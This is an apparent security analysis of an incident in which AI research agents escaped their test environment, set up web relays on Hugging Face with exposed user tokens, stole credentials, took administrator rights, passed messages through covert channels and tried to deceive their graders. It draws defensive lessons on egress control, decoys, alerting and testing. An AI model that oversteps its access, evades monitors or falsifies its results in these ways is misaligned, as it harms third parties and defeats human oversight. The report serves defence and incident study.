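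OpenAI's agents used the Hub this way in May, in a research job that OpenAI has not connected with the July intrusion. The job could reach the internet through a web cache that enforced central rules. The agents were looking for a particular file, and at 19:50 UTC they sent download requests for it to two Hugging Face datasets. They also found six publicly exposed Hugging Face user tokens, and at 20:04 they used one to write to a repository through the cache.

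At 20:49 the agents created a Space to relay web requests to other sites. It returned its first successful response four minutes later, and at 20:54 they used it to search Google for the file's identifier. At 21:08 they used a second person's account to create another relay. They sent the instructions for creating it through the first relay, so that one was still working 19 minutes after they had deployed it.

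To prevent this, the cache would have had to refuse uploads to the Hub, though it could still have allowed downloads. On Hugging Face's side, a read-only token could not have created anything, and a token limited to existing repositories could not have created an application. Creating a program that runs on the platform's machines should have its own permission, separate from the permission to upload files.

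An older copy of *Network Security* mentions a daily limit on the number of repositories each user may create. Such a limit could not have stopped the agents without also stopping users from publishing a first application, because the agents made only one relay with each of two accounts. It would be better to restrict where a new application can connect for its first day or so. The bird application could connect only to the platform's storage at first, then also to the map company once its owner had confirmed the request in a browser.

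The relays' traffic was also unusual because each outgoing request followed an incoming one and went to a destination the visitor chose. An ordinary application tends to contact the same few sites for every visitor. The creation of the second relay was even more unusual, because one person's Space was sending instructions to create a Space in another person's account. Some legitimate applications may copy Spaces for their users, so a platform shouldn't respond with an automatic ban, but this is rare enough that it can hold the new application until someone has reviewed it.

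Hugging Face already had rules against relays. Its policy prohibits tools such as tunnels and proxies and makes violations "subject to immediate action", according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The company also had automatic checks. In *Space flagged as abusive (false positive)*, the user godzilla865 complains that a scanner paused an application because a documentation file contained the word "Cloudflare", the name of a company whose many services include tunnels. The user says the file only mentioned Cloudflare's error messages, but the application may have warranted a closer look anyway because its name, CLIProxy API, suggests a proxy.

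On 25 May, the day before the relays, Hugging Face's abuse handler paused another user's Space under a rule also labelled "Cloudflare". dbillionsss explains in *Keepalive ping (GET /health/ready every 2 minutes)* that the traffic was a scheduled request to stop the free application from going to sleep. Three days later, *Repeated false-positive abuse-handler flags on new Space creation* (2026) reported flags about two seconds after an organisation first uploaded code to a new Space.

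These accounts come from the users, and Hugging Face may have had reasons it didn't publish. But the accounts suggest that the platform could stop an application within seconds, and that some of its checks relied on names. Such checks can miss a relay written from scratch, which doesn't need to mention any known product, and can pause legitimate programs, whose documentation often mentions one. Checks on what an application does with its traffic should therefore catch more relays and pause fewer legitimate programs.

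### What platforms allow by default

The table compares the network rules that several services document for hosted applications or for sandboxes where agents run code. It draws on the Docker and Modal pages, Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*, E2B's *Internet access*, Upstash's policy and a Vercel announcement.

| Service | Outgoing access by default | Limits the customer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Spaces | Any destination, on three web ports | None listed |
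| Modal Sandboxes | Any public address | Full block, approved addresses, approved names (in beta) |
| Vercel Sandbox | Unrestricted | Approved names and address ranges |
| E2B | Unrestricted | Full block, allowed and denied destinations, customer's own proxy |
| Upstash Box | Unrestricted | Full block, approved names and address ranges |
| Docker sandboxes | Web traffic through a filtering proxy | Rules on sites, and for organisations also on request types and paths |

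A platform that runs strangers' programs can't rely on customers to limit their own internet access. An attacker who rents a sandbox will leave it open, so optional limits do little to protect the attacker's victims. Open access by default is convenient because a customer's program works the first time, and it makes some sense when a company rents a sandbox to contain its own agent, since that company has a reason to turn the limits on.

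Hugging Face restricts Spaces to ports 80, 443 and 8080, which mostly carry web traffic. Ports are numbered channels that different kinds of traffic use. O'Reilly, which runs programming exercises, blocks most outgoing access to reduce the risk that learners scan other people's machines, but it also permits those three ports in most exercises. Such limits make it harder to send spam email or try passwords on remote-login services. They wouldn't have affected the May relays, which forwarded web requests.

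The limits on Spaces may be tighter than the documentation suggests. In *n8n Space failing to reach external APIs*, a user can't connect an automated workflow to Facebook or Telegram and suspects a block. A reply in *Calling Wrangler from Docker Space fails to connect* describes a test in which a Space could reach GitHub but not Cloudflare, and cautions that this doesn't prove an intentional block. The cause could equally be a network fault or a refusal at the other end. A platform that blocks destinations should publish the list and return a clear error, so that honest users don't waste time looking for a mistake in their code. Modal, for example, writes a message to the sandbox's log when its list of approved names blocks a connection.

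### Duties to people outside the platform

The victim of an attack from a hosted application usually sees only an IP address that belongs to the platform. If 1,000 applications share that address, the platform can't identify the one responsible unless it has recorded which application made each connection, from which port and when. It needs to keep these records long enough to cover complaints that arrive late, perhaps 90 days. If the platform also gives hosted applications their own published range of addresses, a victim can block them all without losing access to the rest of the platform.

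The victim of an attack from a hosted system needs a way to report it. A security contact for flaws in the platform isn't enough, because someone whose website is under attack from a Space may not have found a flaw. Hugging Face's policy gives an address for users who disagree with a moderation decision, according to ConductAtlas, but an outsider with an urgent complaint needs an address that staff also monitor at weekends. The July agents did most of their work inside Hugging Face on a Saturday and Sunday. The platform's terms should also cover harm done elsewhere. GitHub, for instance, prohibits using its service to spread abuse to other platforms.

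Agents should identify themselves to the sites they visit by giving their operator's name and contact details and a number for the run. A proxy outside the sandbox has to add this information, because an agent trying to hide could leave it out. For encrypted traffic that the proxy doesn't decrypt, the operator can instead publish the IP addresses its agents use.

The July intrusion shows why this would be useful. Hugging Face's evidence included the network name of OpenAI's package service, but nobody connected the intrusion with OpenAI's agents until 20 July, three days after OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. If the source of the traffic had clearly named OpenAI and a staffed contact, Hugging Face might have been able to raise the alarm on 11 July. However, much of the traffic came from the hijacked application at Modal, which carried no such label.

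When a complaint is valid, the platform must be able to immediately stop a single application or a whole class of them, such as all those with the same code or created from the same address. The May agents had six tokens and a second relay within 19 minutes, so removing only the relay in the complaint would have achieved little. Cutting the network connection first, while the program keeps running, protects outsiders and preserves evidence. Platforms that stop applications quickly also need a fast appeals process. godzilla865 removed the file that had triggered the scanner but still couldn't restart the application, and another user could only suggest writing to Hugging Face's support staff.

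### Whether attacks will close open platforms

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, fears that repeated attacks will force open-source AI platforms to restrict access, according to Clubic's report on her interview with a TechCrunch podcast. A platform might let only verified members publish models, or check developers' profiles before giving them access to some functions. This would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part. She says that the openness that makes a community a target also makes it unique, and that Hugging Face has to be permissive towards contributors.

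Zach Steindler, who works on supply-chain security at GitHub, is more optimistic, saying that security can improve without restricting contributors' access. GitHub has tightened the rules for publishing JavaScript packages while keeping its platform open. Solaiman would probably object to the cost, since she points out that not every platform can afford the monitoring that Hugging Face is adding. A small company that can't pay people to investigate suspicious traffic, as a large one can, may have to choose between broad restrictions and no protection.

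Egress control applies only to programs that run on the platform, so it is a separate question from whether powerful models should be available to download, though public debate often mixes the two. Hugging Face could restrict every Space's connections and still let anyone publish a model, or download one without an account. The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents, it embarked on a crusade* describes how Hugging Face's Clément Delangue has campaigned for open models since the intrusion, while OpenAI and Anthropic argue that some models are too dangerous to release. A chart that Delangue posted showed uploads to the Hub rising by 58% in the two weeks after the attack, so the intrusion doesn't seem to have frightened contributors away.

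The conflict is sharper for hosted applications, because many honest ones need the internet. A platform could reply with tiers of network access.

| Tier | Where the application can connect | How the owner gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The platform's storage and package mirror, for reading only | Automatically |
| Named sites | Up to ten sites that the owner lists | By confirming the list in a browser, after an automatic check |
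| Open | Any public address, with a volume limit | By explaining the need to a reviewer |

The bird application and the workflow that contacts Facebook and Telegram would both need the middle tier. Because people can post to Facebook and Telegram, a thief could still send data out through them. The automatic check should refer such sites to a human reviewer or permit only the requests that the application needs. A research assistant that opens whatever pages its users ask about needs the open tier, and its owner would have to wait for approval.

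The May relays would have started in the basic tier and failed to reach Google. The agents had the owners' tokens but not their passwords, so they couldn't have confirmed a longer list in a browser. For this to work, the platform must set the tier for each application rather than for the account, or anyone who stole a trusted user's token would also get that user's open access. A patient attacker with a plausible explanation could still get approval, so the platform would also need to monitor applications with open access.

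If 5% of the Hub's 1 million applications needed open access and each review took ten minutes, clearing the initial queue would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work. Hugging Face could manage that over a few months, but a small platform couldn't, which supports Solaiman's point about cost. Small platforms could offer only the lower two tiers and leave the open tier to services that can supervise it.

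Charging for access is a cheaper way to help identify people, because it creates payment records. Hugging Face now requires a paid plan to create Spaces that run code, although free accounts in good standing can have up to two of one type, on shared GPUs. Its documentation doesn't present this as a security measure. Users in *Official Community Complaint* object that the change came without warning and shuts out independent developers. In *Gradio SDK now marked as "Paid" when creating a new Space*, a nonprofit that teaches 13- to 18-year-olds reports that students with new free accounts could no longer choose Gradio, the tool they used to publish simple chatbots in a summer lesson.

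A payment rule would not have stopped the agents of 26 May if any of the exposed tokens belonged to a paying user, while the students would have had no such way around it. Tiers of network access treat the two groups more sensibly. The students could publish a classroom chatbot free in the basic tier, because a chatbot whose model runs on the platform needs no outside connection.

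## Detecting and containing an intrusion that moves at machine speed

Hugging Face's security team cut off the July agents' network access on Monday 13 July, between 44 and 58 hours after a worker first exposed its credentials. The company's software had already linked signs of an attack, but it did not page the on-call engineer.

A platform can shorten that delay by preparing its response in advance. The steps have an order:

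1. Send logs to a system that workers can't alter.
2. Plant decoy credentials that no legitimate program uses.
3. Combine weak signals into a single alert.
4. Page a person who has the authority to stop the affected work.
5. Isolate the suspect worker automatically, without waiting for that person.
6. Close the way in, then replace every credential the intruder could have read.
7. Rebuild the affected machines from clean copies.
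8. Notify the authorities, customers and any other company involved.

An operator has to remove the intruder from a machine before putting replacement credentials on it. Suppose an intruder controls a preview worker and the operator changes the worker's database password. The worker needs the new password to do its job, so the intruder can read it within a minute of its arrival, while the operator wrongly believes it is safe. In July the agents collected credentials from Hugging Face's dataset workers again about 36 hours after the first theft, and would have picked up any replacements stored there. An operator can still revoke a stolen credential immediately if the service can stop for a while.

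Rebuilding a machine destroys evidence, so responders should first copy its memory and disk. They also need to search any storage they keep. At OpenAI, agents left a stolen signing key in the package service's cache on 13 July, and other agents found and used it six days later.

Notification comes last because a full account takes time, but the law may require a first notice within a day.

### Logs and decoys

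An intruder who controls a worker can change any log stored on it, so the worker should send each entry directly to a separate account, using a credential that can add entries but not read or delete them. There is some evidence that this separation works. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to erase or falsify records of their cheating, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

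The monitoring system's credentials need protection too. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Depending on what those credentials permitted, an intruder might have been able to interfere with the tool.

A worker's log also doesn't record what an intruder does elsewhere with a stolen credential. Elastic, which sells security software, recommends combining records from each machine with audit logs from the cluster's control system and the cloud. The machine records might show a worker reading a credential at noon, and the audit logs might show an unfamiliar address using it half an hour later.

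Elastic suggests alerts for outcomes such as a worker starting a command shell or contacting an unusual destination, even if the worker is an approved program. *The agent was cheating on a test*, a post on Anzenna's company blog that draws on Hugging Face's timeline, adds alerts for the creation of a privileged pod and the use of a node's credentials from an outside address. None of these alerts requires reading the traffic, most of which the July agents had encoded.

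Refused requests are useful signals too. Anzenna reports that the agents twice tried to connect to the Hub's own database, which accepted connections only from listed origins, and both attempts timed out. The restriction worked, but an attempt to reach that database from an unlisted origin should still trigger an alert.

A decoy credential looks real but gives no access, and it raises an alarm when anyone tries to use it. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends setting up fake identities, credentials, package registries and clusters, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. SANS also says the July reconnaissance consisted of probes that were each too minor to escalate.

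The July agents often tested the credentials they found and shared the ones that worked, which supports using decoys. A fake database password in each worker's settings would probably have raised an alarm on the morning of 11 July. If every worker had a different fake password, the alarm would also have shown which worker leaked it. But an intruder who copies a decoy without trying it doesn't trigger an alarm, so decoys can't replace the other alerts.

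### Combining weak signals

Suppose a platform has 1,000 workers and watches for three signs of trouble, each of which appears independently on 1% of healthy workers every day. With a separate alert for each sign, staff get 30 false alarms a day and soon stop reading them. If the alert requires all three signs on the same worker, they get about one false alarm every 1,000 days.

The calculation assumes that the signs are unrelated, but a software update might cause all three at once, and an intruder might show only two. It still explains why platforms combine signals.

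Hugging Face sorts its security alerts partly with a language model, which separates real signals from daily noise. The company says that correlating those signals revealed the intrusion. Accounts of its later timeline differ on what went wrong. According to noze, the signals were never combined while the attack was under way. Anzenna quotes the timeline as saying that the software combined them into "a coherent attack signal", but failed to raise the alert's priority and so never paged anyone. Anzenna's version fits Hugging Face's own disclosure better.

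Nobody has published when the software produced that signal, so outsiders can't calculate how much time was lost because nobody was paged. Most of the intrusion took place on a Saturday and Sunday, when fewer people would have been watching for alerts. Hugging Face says a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Reading 17,000 events

To work out what the intruding agents had done, Hugging Face had language-model agents analyze the full log of more than 17,000 events. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

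The log was confusing even by the standards of such work. SANS describes events mixed with the agents' monologues and with test code that looked like malicious software. Elastic lists signs that helped responders recognise an automated attacker:

- It repeated actions that had already succeeded.
- It followed a skilled step with a malformed or pointless command.
- Its searches contained terms from the test it was trying to pass.

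These signs are better for sorting evidence than for blocking traffic, because an honest but badly written program can also repeat itself.

An agent that analyses logs can report a false connection between two events, so a person should check each important finding against the original log. The log also contains text the attacker wrote, which might include instructions aimed at whoever analyses it. The agent should therefore work on a copy, without credentials or internet access.

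### When the commercial models refused

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. noze reports that Hugging Face used a quantised version, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

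By running the model on its own machines, Hugging Face also avoided sending the stolen credentials referenced in the log outside the company.

The providers have a reasonable defence, because a request to decode a working attack looks much the same whether it comes from the victim or the attacker, and an attacker can easily claim to be the victim. Hugging Face itself describes its experience as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and says it was passing its feedback to the providers.

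A provider could check a company's identity in advance and relax the filters for its security staff. SANS objects that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." I think SANS is right about emergencies, since the provider could withdraw the exception, or its filters could still block an unfamiliar kind of evidence. But an exception is useful for everyday security work, and a commercial model may be better at that work than the fallback model.

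Most of the changes described since then fall to defenders. Hugging Face advises them to choose and vet a model they can run on their own machines before an incident, and noze recommends naming that model in the response plan. SANS Internet Storm Center warns more broadly that teams shouldn't assume their tools will work on real attack material. A platform can test the model on an old, harmless log with known answers.

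Small platforms may not have the hardware for the analysis Hugging Face did. In the comments on its disclosure, one reader asks whether a company without large GPU servers could do the same. Another replies that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop machines, but gives no measurements, so a platform should test this setup before depending on it.

### The warnings at OpenAI

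OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. By then, agents had held administrator rights on the service for about a day.

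The decision is easier to understand given that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. An alert about an attack could look like the test working as intended, but the agents weren't attacking the assigned target.

The agents kept going until the package service failed late on 4 July. The next day, an alert led responders to an unauthorised user and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to JFrog.

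This repaired the service competently but didn't address why the agents had attacked it. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC agents were back on the internet.

In its report, OpenAI admits that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. If the company had stopped the test on 27 June until somebody explained the agents' behaviour, it would have had two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

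### Two investigations of one intrusion

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert about unusual requests in OpenAI's cloud account started a separate investigation that at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two because of the intrusion into its own systems (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face also recognised the outside account and the name of OpenAI's package service from its own evidence.

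The companies might have made the connection on 17 July if they had compared such details then. After an intrusion, a platform should quickly give its large customers and suppliers a private list of the addresses, account names and credential fingerprints involved. A fingerprint lets another company check whether it holds the same credential without revealing the credential itself.

### Owner, authority and deadline

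Hugging Face's alert never reached a person. OpenAI's alert of 27 June did, but no rule made the people who received it stop the test while its behaviour remained unexplained. An alert therefore needs a named person on duty who is allowed to stop the work without asking a manager, and a deadline after which the work stops unless somebody has shown that it is safe.

With the deadline, somebody must show that an unusual test is harmless before it can continue, whereas otherwise it would run until somebody showed that it was dangerous. The responders on 27 June could hardly have shown that the test was harmless, because they knew the agents were using the package service to move around the network.

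OpenAI has now adopted a similar rule. Its monitors examine the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and OpenAI aims to have them notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

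OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail. The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, didn't prevent it, so the duty to pause may matter more than paging the team earlier.

### A response budget

Suppose a platform pages a person within 15 minutes of a signal and requires a decision within another 30. At the average rate of 11 July, the agents would carry out about 80 actions before the page and a total of about 240 before the decision. An automatic cut-off that takes ten seconds would allow about one action.

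The table compares these times with the intrusion, assuming each event triggers an alert immediately. The last row shows OpenAI's own alert of 19 July.

| Event that triggers the alert (UTC) | Next serious step | Gap | Decision after 45 minutes | Cut-off after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker exposes credentials, 04:38 on 11 July | Agents share them | 26 minutes | Too late | In time if it also revokes them |
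| First command on a worker, 16:07 | Agents retrieve cloud credentials from several workers | 1 hour 51 minutes | In time | In time |
| Root on a node, 19:53 | Agents take the VPN key | 25 minutes | Too late | In time |
| Connector credential used, 22:43 | Administrator rights on two clusters | 1 second | Too late | Too late |
| OpenAI's alert, 12:03 on 19 July | Agents read 956 secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes | In time | In time |

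A person could have responded to the first command in time, although the agents would still have had the credentials they stole that morning. Anzenna reports that the connector credential gave the agents administrator rights on two clusters within one second. That was too fast for anyone to respond, so only narrower permissions would have helped.

OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 on 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. A decision within 45 minutes of the alert would have come almost two hours before the agents read the secrets. Early on 20 July, responders still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 repositories used for messages.

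Automatic cut-offs cause little disruption if each one affects only a small part of the platform. Suppose a detector raises 20 false alarms a day and each one pauses a preview worker for five minutes. With 1,000 workers, the platform loses 100 of its 1.44 million daily worker-minutes, and a few users wait for a preview. If each alarm instead disconnected the production database for five minutes, the whole platform would be down for 100 minutes a day. Software should therefore isolate single workers and revoke their credentials, while a person decides whether to disconnect the database.

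An attacker could also set off false alarms to stop everyone's previews. To prevent this, the platform can pause all files from the account that caused the first few alarms, and page a person if the alarms continue from other accounts.

### What the companies have repaired

Both companies published lists of repairs. The last column of the table shows whether their reports, or the other accounts cited here, mention an outside check of the repair itself.

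| Company | Repair | Status according to the company | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Closed the dataset loader's weaknesses | Done | None mentioned |
| Hugging Face | Rebuilt compromised nodes | Done | None mentioned |
| Hugging Face | Replaced stolen credentials | Done, with wider replacement begun | None mentioned |
| Hugging Face | Stricter admission controls | Done | None mentioned |
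| Hugging Face | Paging within minutes on any day | Done | None mentioned |
| OpenAI | Fixes for flaws in the package software | Done | JFrog reproduced the flaws and helped validate the fixes |
| OpenAI | Package service removed from research sandboxes | Done | None mentioned |
| OpenAI | Virtual machines and two layers of network control | Required for high-risk code | None mentioned |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of models' reasoning | Expanding | None mentioned |
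| OpenAI | Decoy-based tripwires and automatic test probes | Being added | None mentioned |
| OpenAI | Tools to stop a whole class of tests | In development | None mentioned |

JFrog had a stake in the outcome, since the flaws were in its own product, but it could at least test the fixes directly.

The companies did bring in outsiders for other work. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists to investigate and to review its security policies. OpenAI asked CrowdStrike and its other advisers to help identify improvements. According to Breached.company, METR and Redwood Research worked on site without payment, and four published accounts agree on the forensics. That agreement makes the accounts of the intrusion more credible, but it doesn't show that the repairs work. OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog, which were all involved in the incident, published three of the four accounts.

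An outsider can easily check some repairs. For example, a tester could upload a dataset that refers to a harmless marker file on the worker and see whether the preview reveals it. It is harder to test whether someone would stop a profitable service after an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and a written policy can't prove that they would.

### Who must hear about an intrusion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the companies are based. The company responsible for personal data must notify a data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. A platform that only stores personal data on a customer's behalf must inform the customer without undue delay,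 and the customer handles any notification to the authority.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, also covers serious disruption and damage that involve no personal data. Cloud providers above a certain size must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must submit a final report within a month of that notification. A large hosting platform operating in the EU would probably have to comply, but the details depend on its legal structure and national law.

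If Hugging Face became aware of the intrusion at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, the time of the last recovered action, an early warning under NIS2 would have been due 24 hours later. Notifications with a 72-hour limit would have been due at 14:14 on 16 July, the day of its public disclosure. Its staff must have known somewhat earlier, since they had already cut the agents' access. European regulators generally consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data. An unread alert might therefore not count as awareness, but the company also has a duty to detect breaches promptly.

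The search-query metadata that the agents read can be personal data if it reveals who made a search. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions a report to law enforcement but not one to a data-protection authority. The company may still have notified one, because such notifications are often confidential.

The United States has no single breach-notification law. Every state has its own, and most apply only to specific kinds of personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security or driving licence number. They usually would not cover source code or search metadata. Publicly traded companies must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Hugging Face is privately owned, but if Nvidia completes its purchase of the company, Nvidia will have to decide whether future intrusions are material.

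Hugging Face advised users generally to replace their tokens, although no deadline in these laws required it to. Such advice lets people protect themselves before a company knows exactly which users a breach affected.

### Liability for what an agent does

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. In the Morris worm case, an appeals court ruled that prosecutors had to prove Robert Morris intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage. OpenAI's staff intended neither the access nor the damage. One commenter on the blog Schneier on Security says OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness and sees a gap in the law. Prosecutors could argue that the agents' intentions count as the company's, but a court would have to accept a new legal theory.

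Somebody who sued for negligence would have to show that OpenAI owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused their loss, but they wouldn't have to show intent. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July would be important evidence, because they show that staff knew the agents were breaking into systems outside their task. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face's weaknesses contributed to the damage, and that nobody had seen agents behave like this before.

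Hugging Face has decided not to sue OpenAI, but its decision doesn't bind anyone else. The agents also used other people's accounts and took over a Modal customer's application. In late August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident. Axios reports that other state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents.

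A hosting platform in such a case might be the victim, or it might have ignored complaints about a hosted agent that was attacking somebody else. As soon as the platform suspects an intrusion, it should suspend the automatic deletion of relevant logs and record who received each alert, what they decided and when.

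## Testing the safeguards and judging a platform

A platform needs tests that it can repeat, because a repair can stop working when an engineer later changes a setting for another reason. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

### Statements that a test can disprove

The claim "No processing worker can read a database password" can be tested, because a single worker that finds a password disproves it. OpenAI calls such statements security invariants, meaning properties that must stay true however the system changes. A claim like "Our workers are securely isolated" can't be tested until someone defines what would count as failure.

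The wording determines what the tester has to check. "No processing worker" includes a worker that an engineer started by hand last night, so the tester should take the list of workers from the cluster's control system instead of a document. "Read" covers every route to the password, so the tester has to check more than whether datasets can run code. That check alone would have missed the first leak of 11 July, which needed no code.

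The table gives ten statements for a platform like the ones in earlier sections. The intervals are starting points.

| Statement | Test | Pass condition | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No processing worker can read a database password | Store a fake password beside the real one, then look for it from every kind of worker | No worker finds it | Daily and after each release |
| A preview contains only data from the uploaded file | Upload harmless samples, in every accepted format, that refer to a marker outside the file | The loader rejects every reference | Weekly and after each loader change |
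| No pod with untrusted work can reach the cloud metadata service | Try to connect from every namespace in every cluster | Every attempt fails and leaves a log entry | Daily |
| The cluster refuses untrusted pods that ask for host access | Request a harmless pod with each forbidden setting | The cluster refuses them all | Daily |
| A basic-tier application reaches only the platform's storage and package mirror | Try to contact an outside test server, directly and through each permitted service | The server receives nothing | Daily |
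| A preview job's credential works for one file and ten minutes | Use a test credential on another file, then on its own file after 11 minutes | Both attempts fail | Daily |
| No service can copy the signing key | Ask for the key with each service's identity | The key store refuses and logs every request | Monthly and after each permission change |
| The support agent can read only the current customer's rows | Log in as one test customer and ask for another's records | The database returns nothing | After each change to roles or tables |
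| Use of a decoy credential pages a person within 15 minutes | Use a decoy without warning, sometimes at a weekend | Someone responds and decides within another 30 minutes | Monthly |
| No production credential can delete a backup | Try to delete a test backup, and restore a real one on a separate server | The deletion fails and the restored tables match | Weekly for deletion, nightly for restoring |

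A daily test can leave a new mistake undetected for almost 24 hours. In July the agents got from the first leaked credential to several internal clusters in about 18 hours, so the quick tests should also run whenever somebody changes the relevant settings.

The tests themselves can break. If somebody renames the fake password, the first test will pass every day without checking anything. To catch this, the tester can occasionally give the fake password to an isolated worker and confirm that the test fails.

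### Red teams and rehearsals

Scripted tests check only for problems that somebody has already thought of. A red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's consent, looks for unanticipated combinations of settings, such as a permission that seems harmless in one service but exposes a secret in another.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five foreign partner agencies, recommends red-team exercises with several agents at once and chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. It also advises testers to vary an agent's tools, its network access and the presence of other agents, and warns that agents may behave differently when they are being tested. A support agent that behaved well alone in a test could therefore still misbehave in production.

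Staff need practice too. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, recommends a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident and decide what they would do. Its scenarios include a company's own agent attacking somebody else, a commercial model refusing to analyse the evidence, and several serious breaches at the same time. The exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may disconnect the database, but the platform also has to try the disconnection in a test environment to find out whether it works.

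### Letting agents do the testing

OpenAI advises organisations to have their own AI agents continuously try to break their security invariants. An agent can repeat a search every night that a human tester would find tedious, and it can follow clues that a script would miss. OpenAI is still working towards this itself. In August, its existing security and red-team staff were doing the initial assessments, and more autonomous testing was under development.

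OpenAI's report doesn't give the share of faults that such agents find. They clearly find some, as the July agents did in JFrog's package service. But a list of discoveries doesn't show how many faults the agents missed, how many hours each discovery took, or how many false reports came with it.

A platform can measure its agents' detection rate by planting harmless faults. If the agents find 16 out of 20, the rate is 80% for faults of that kind. The platform can also estimate how many real faults remain by comparing the agents' findings with those of a human team that works separately. Suppose the humans find 12 faults and the agents find 15, with nine on both lists. The agents have found three-quarters of the humans' faults. If their 15 are also three-quarters of all the faults, there are 20 in total. The two teams have found 18 of them, which leaves about two. The true number remaining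 is probably higher, because faults that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other.

An agent told to break an invariant that holds has an impossible task, and long runs on impossible tasks helped cause the July intrusion. A testing agent should therefore have a time limit, and its instructions and scoring should treat "no way found" as a good result. It also needs the same egress control as any other untrusted program, its own narrow credentials, and a stop button it can't reach. Shorter runs will miss some faults, but human testers can look for those.

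The platform shouldn't rely on the agent's report of success, since the July agents tried to deceive their scorer. An outside log or a marker value that only a real breach would reveal is better evidence.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a tester sends a preview worker 300 different files, chosen at random from a large collection of hostile samples, and the worker handles all of them safely. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make that chance even smaller. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean trials approximates this bound, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

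A safeguard that fails 1% of the time is poor protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and the July agents carried out more than 17,000 actions.

The larger difficulty is that the calculation applies only to files drawn from the same collection in the same way, and an attacker chooses the file. Suppose the worker mishandles one file in 10,000. The tester's 300 files have a 3% chance of including such a file, but an attacker who has read the loader's source code can pick one deliberately and succeed every time.

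The 300 trials may also be less independent than they seem. If all the files test the same feature of the same loader, the trials provide little more evidence than a single trial would.

Attackers can adapt to a repair, as they did on OpenAI's package service. According to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said at a security conference that the agents had rebuilt their message board four days after the company shut it down. The agents had previously left messages in files, and they switched to putting them in folder names. A tester who repeated the old method after the repair could have recorded 300 or even 3,000 clean trials while the agents communicated by the new one.

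The claim being tested should therefore rule out a result by any method, as in "no two sandboxes can exchange messages." After each repair, a red team should try to get the same result another way. Random trials are still useful for estimating how often a worker fails on malformed files from honest users, because those users aren't trying to make it fail.

### When two layers fail together

OpenAI recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective. Their independence greatly affects how many attempts get past all of them. Suppose a sandbox and a separate firewall each fail to stop one attempt in 100. If their failures are unrelated, the firewall misses one in 100 of the attempts that get past the sandbox, so one attempt in 10,000 gets past both.

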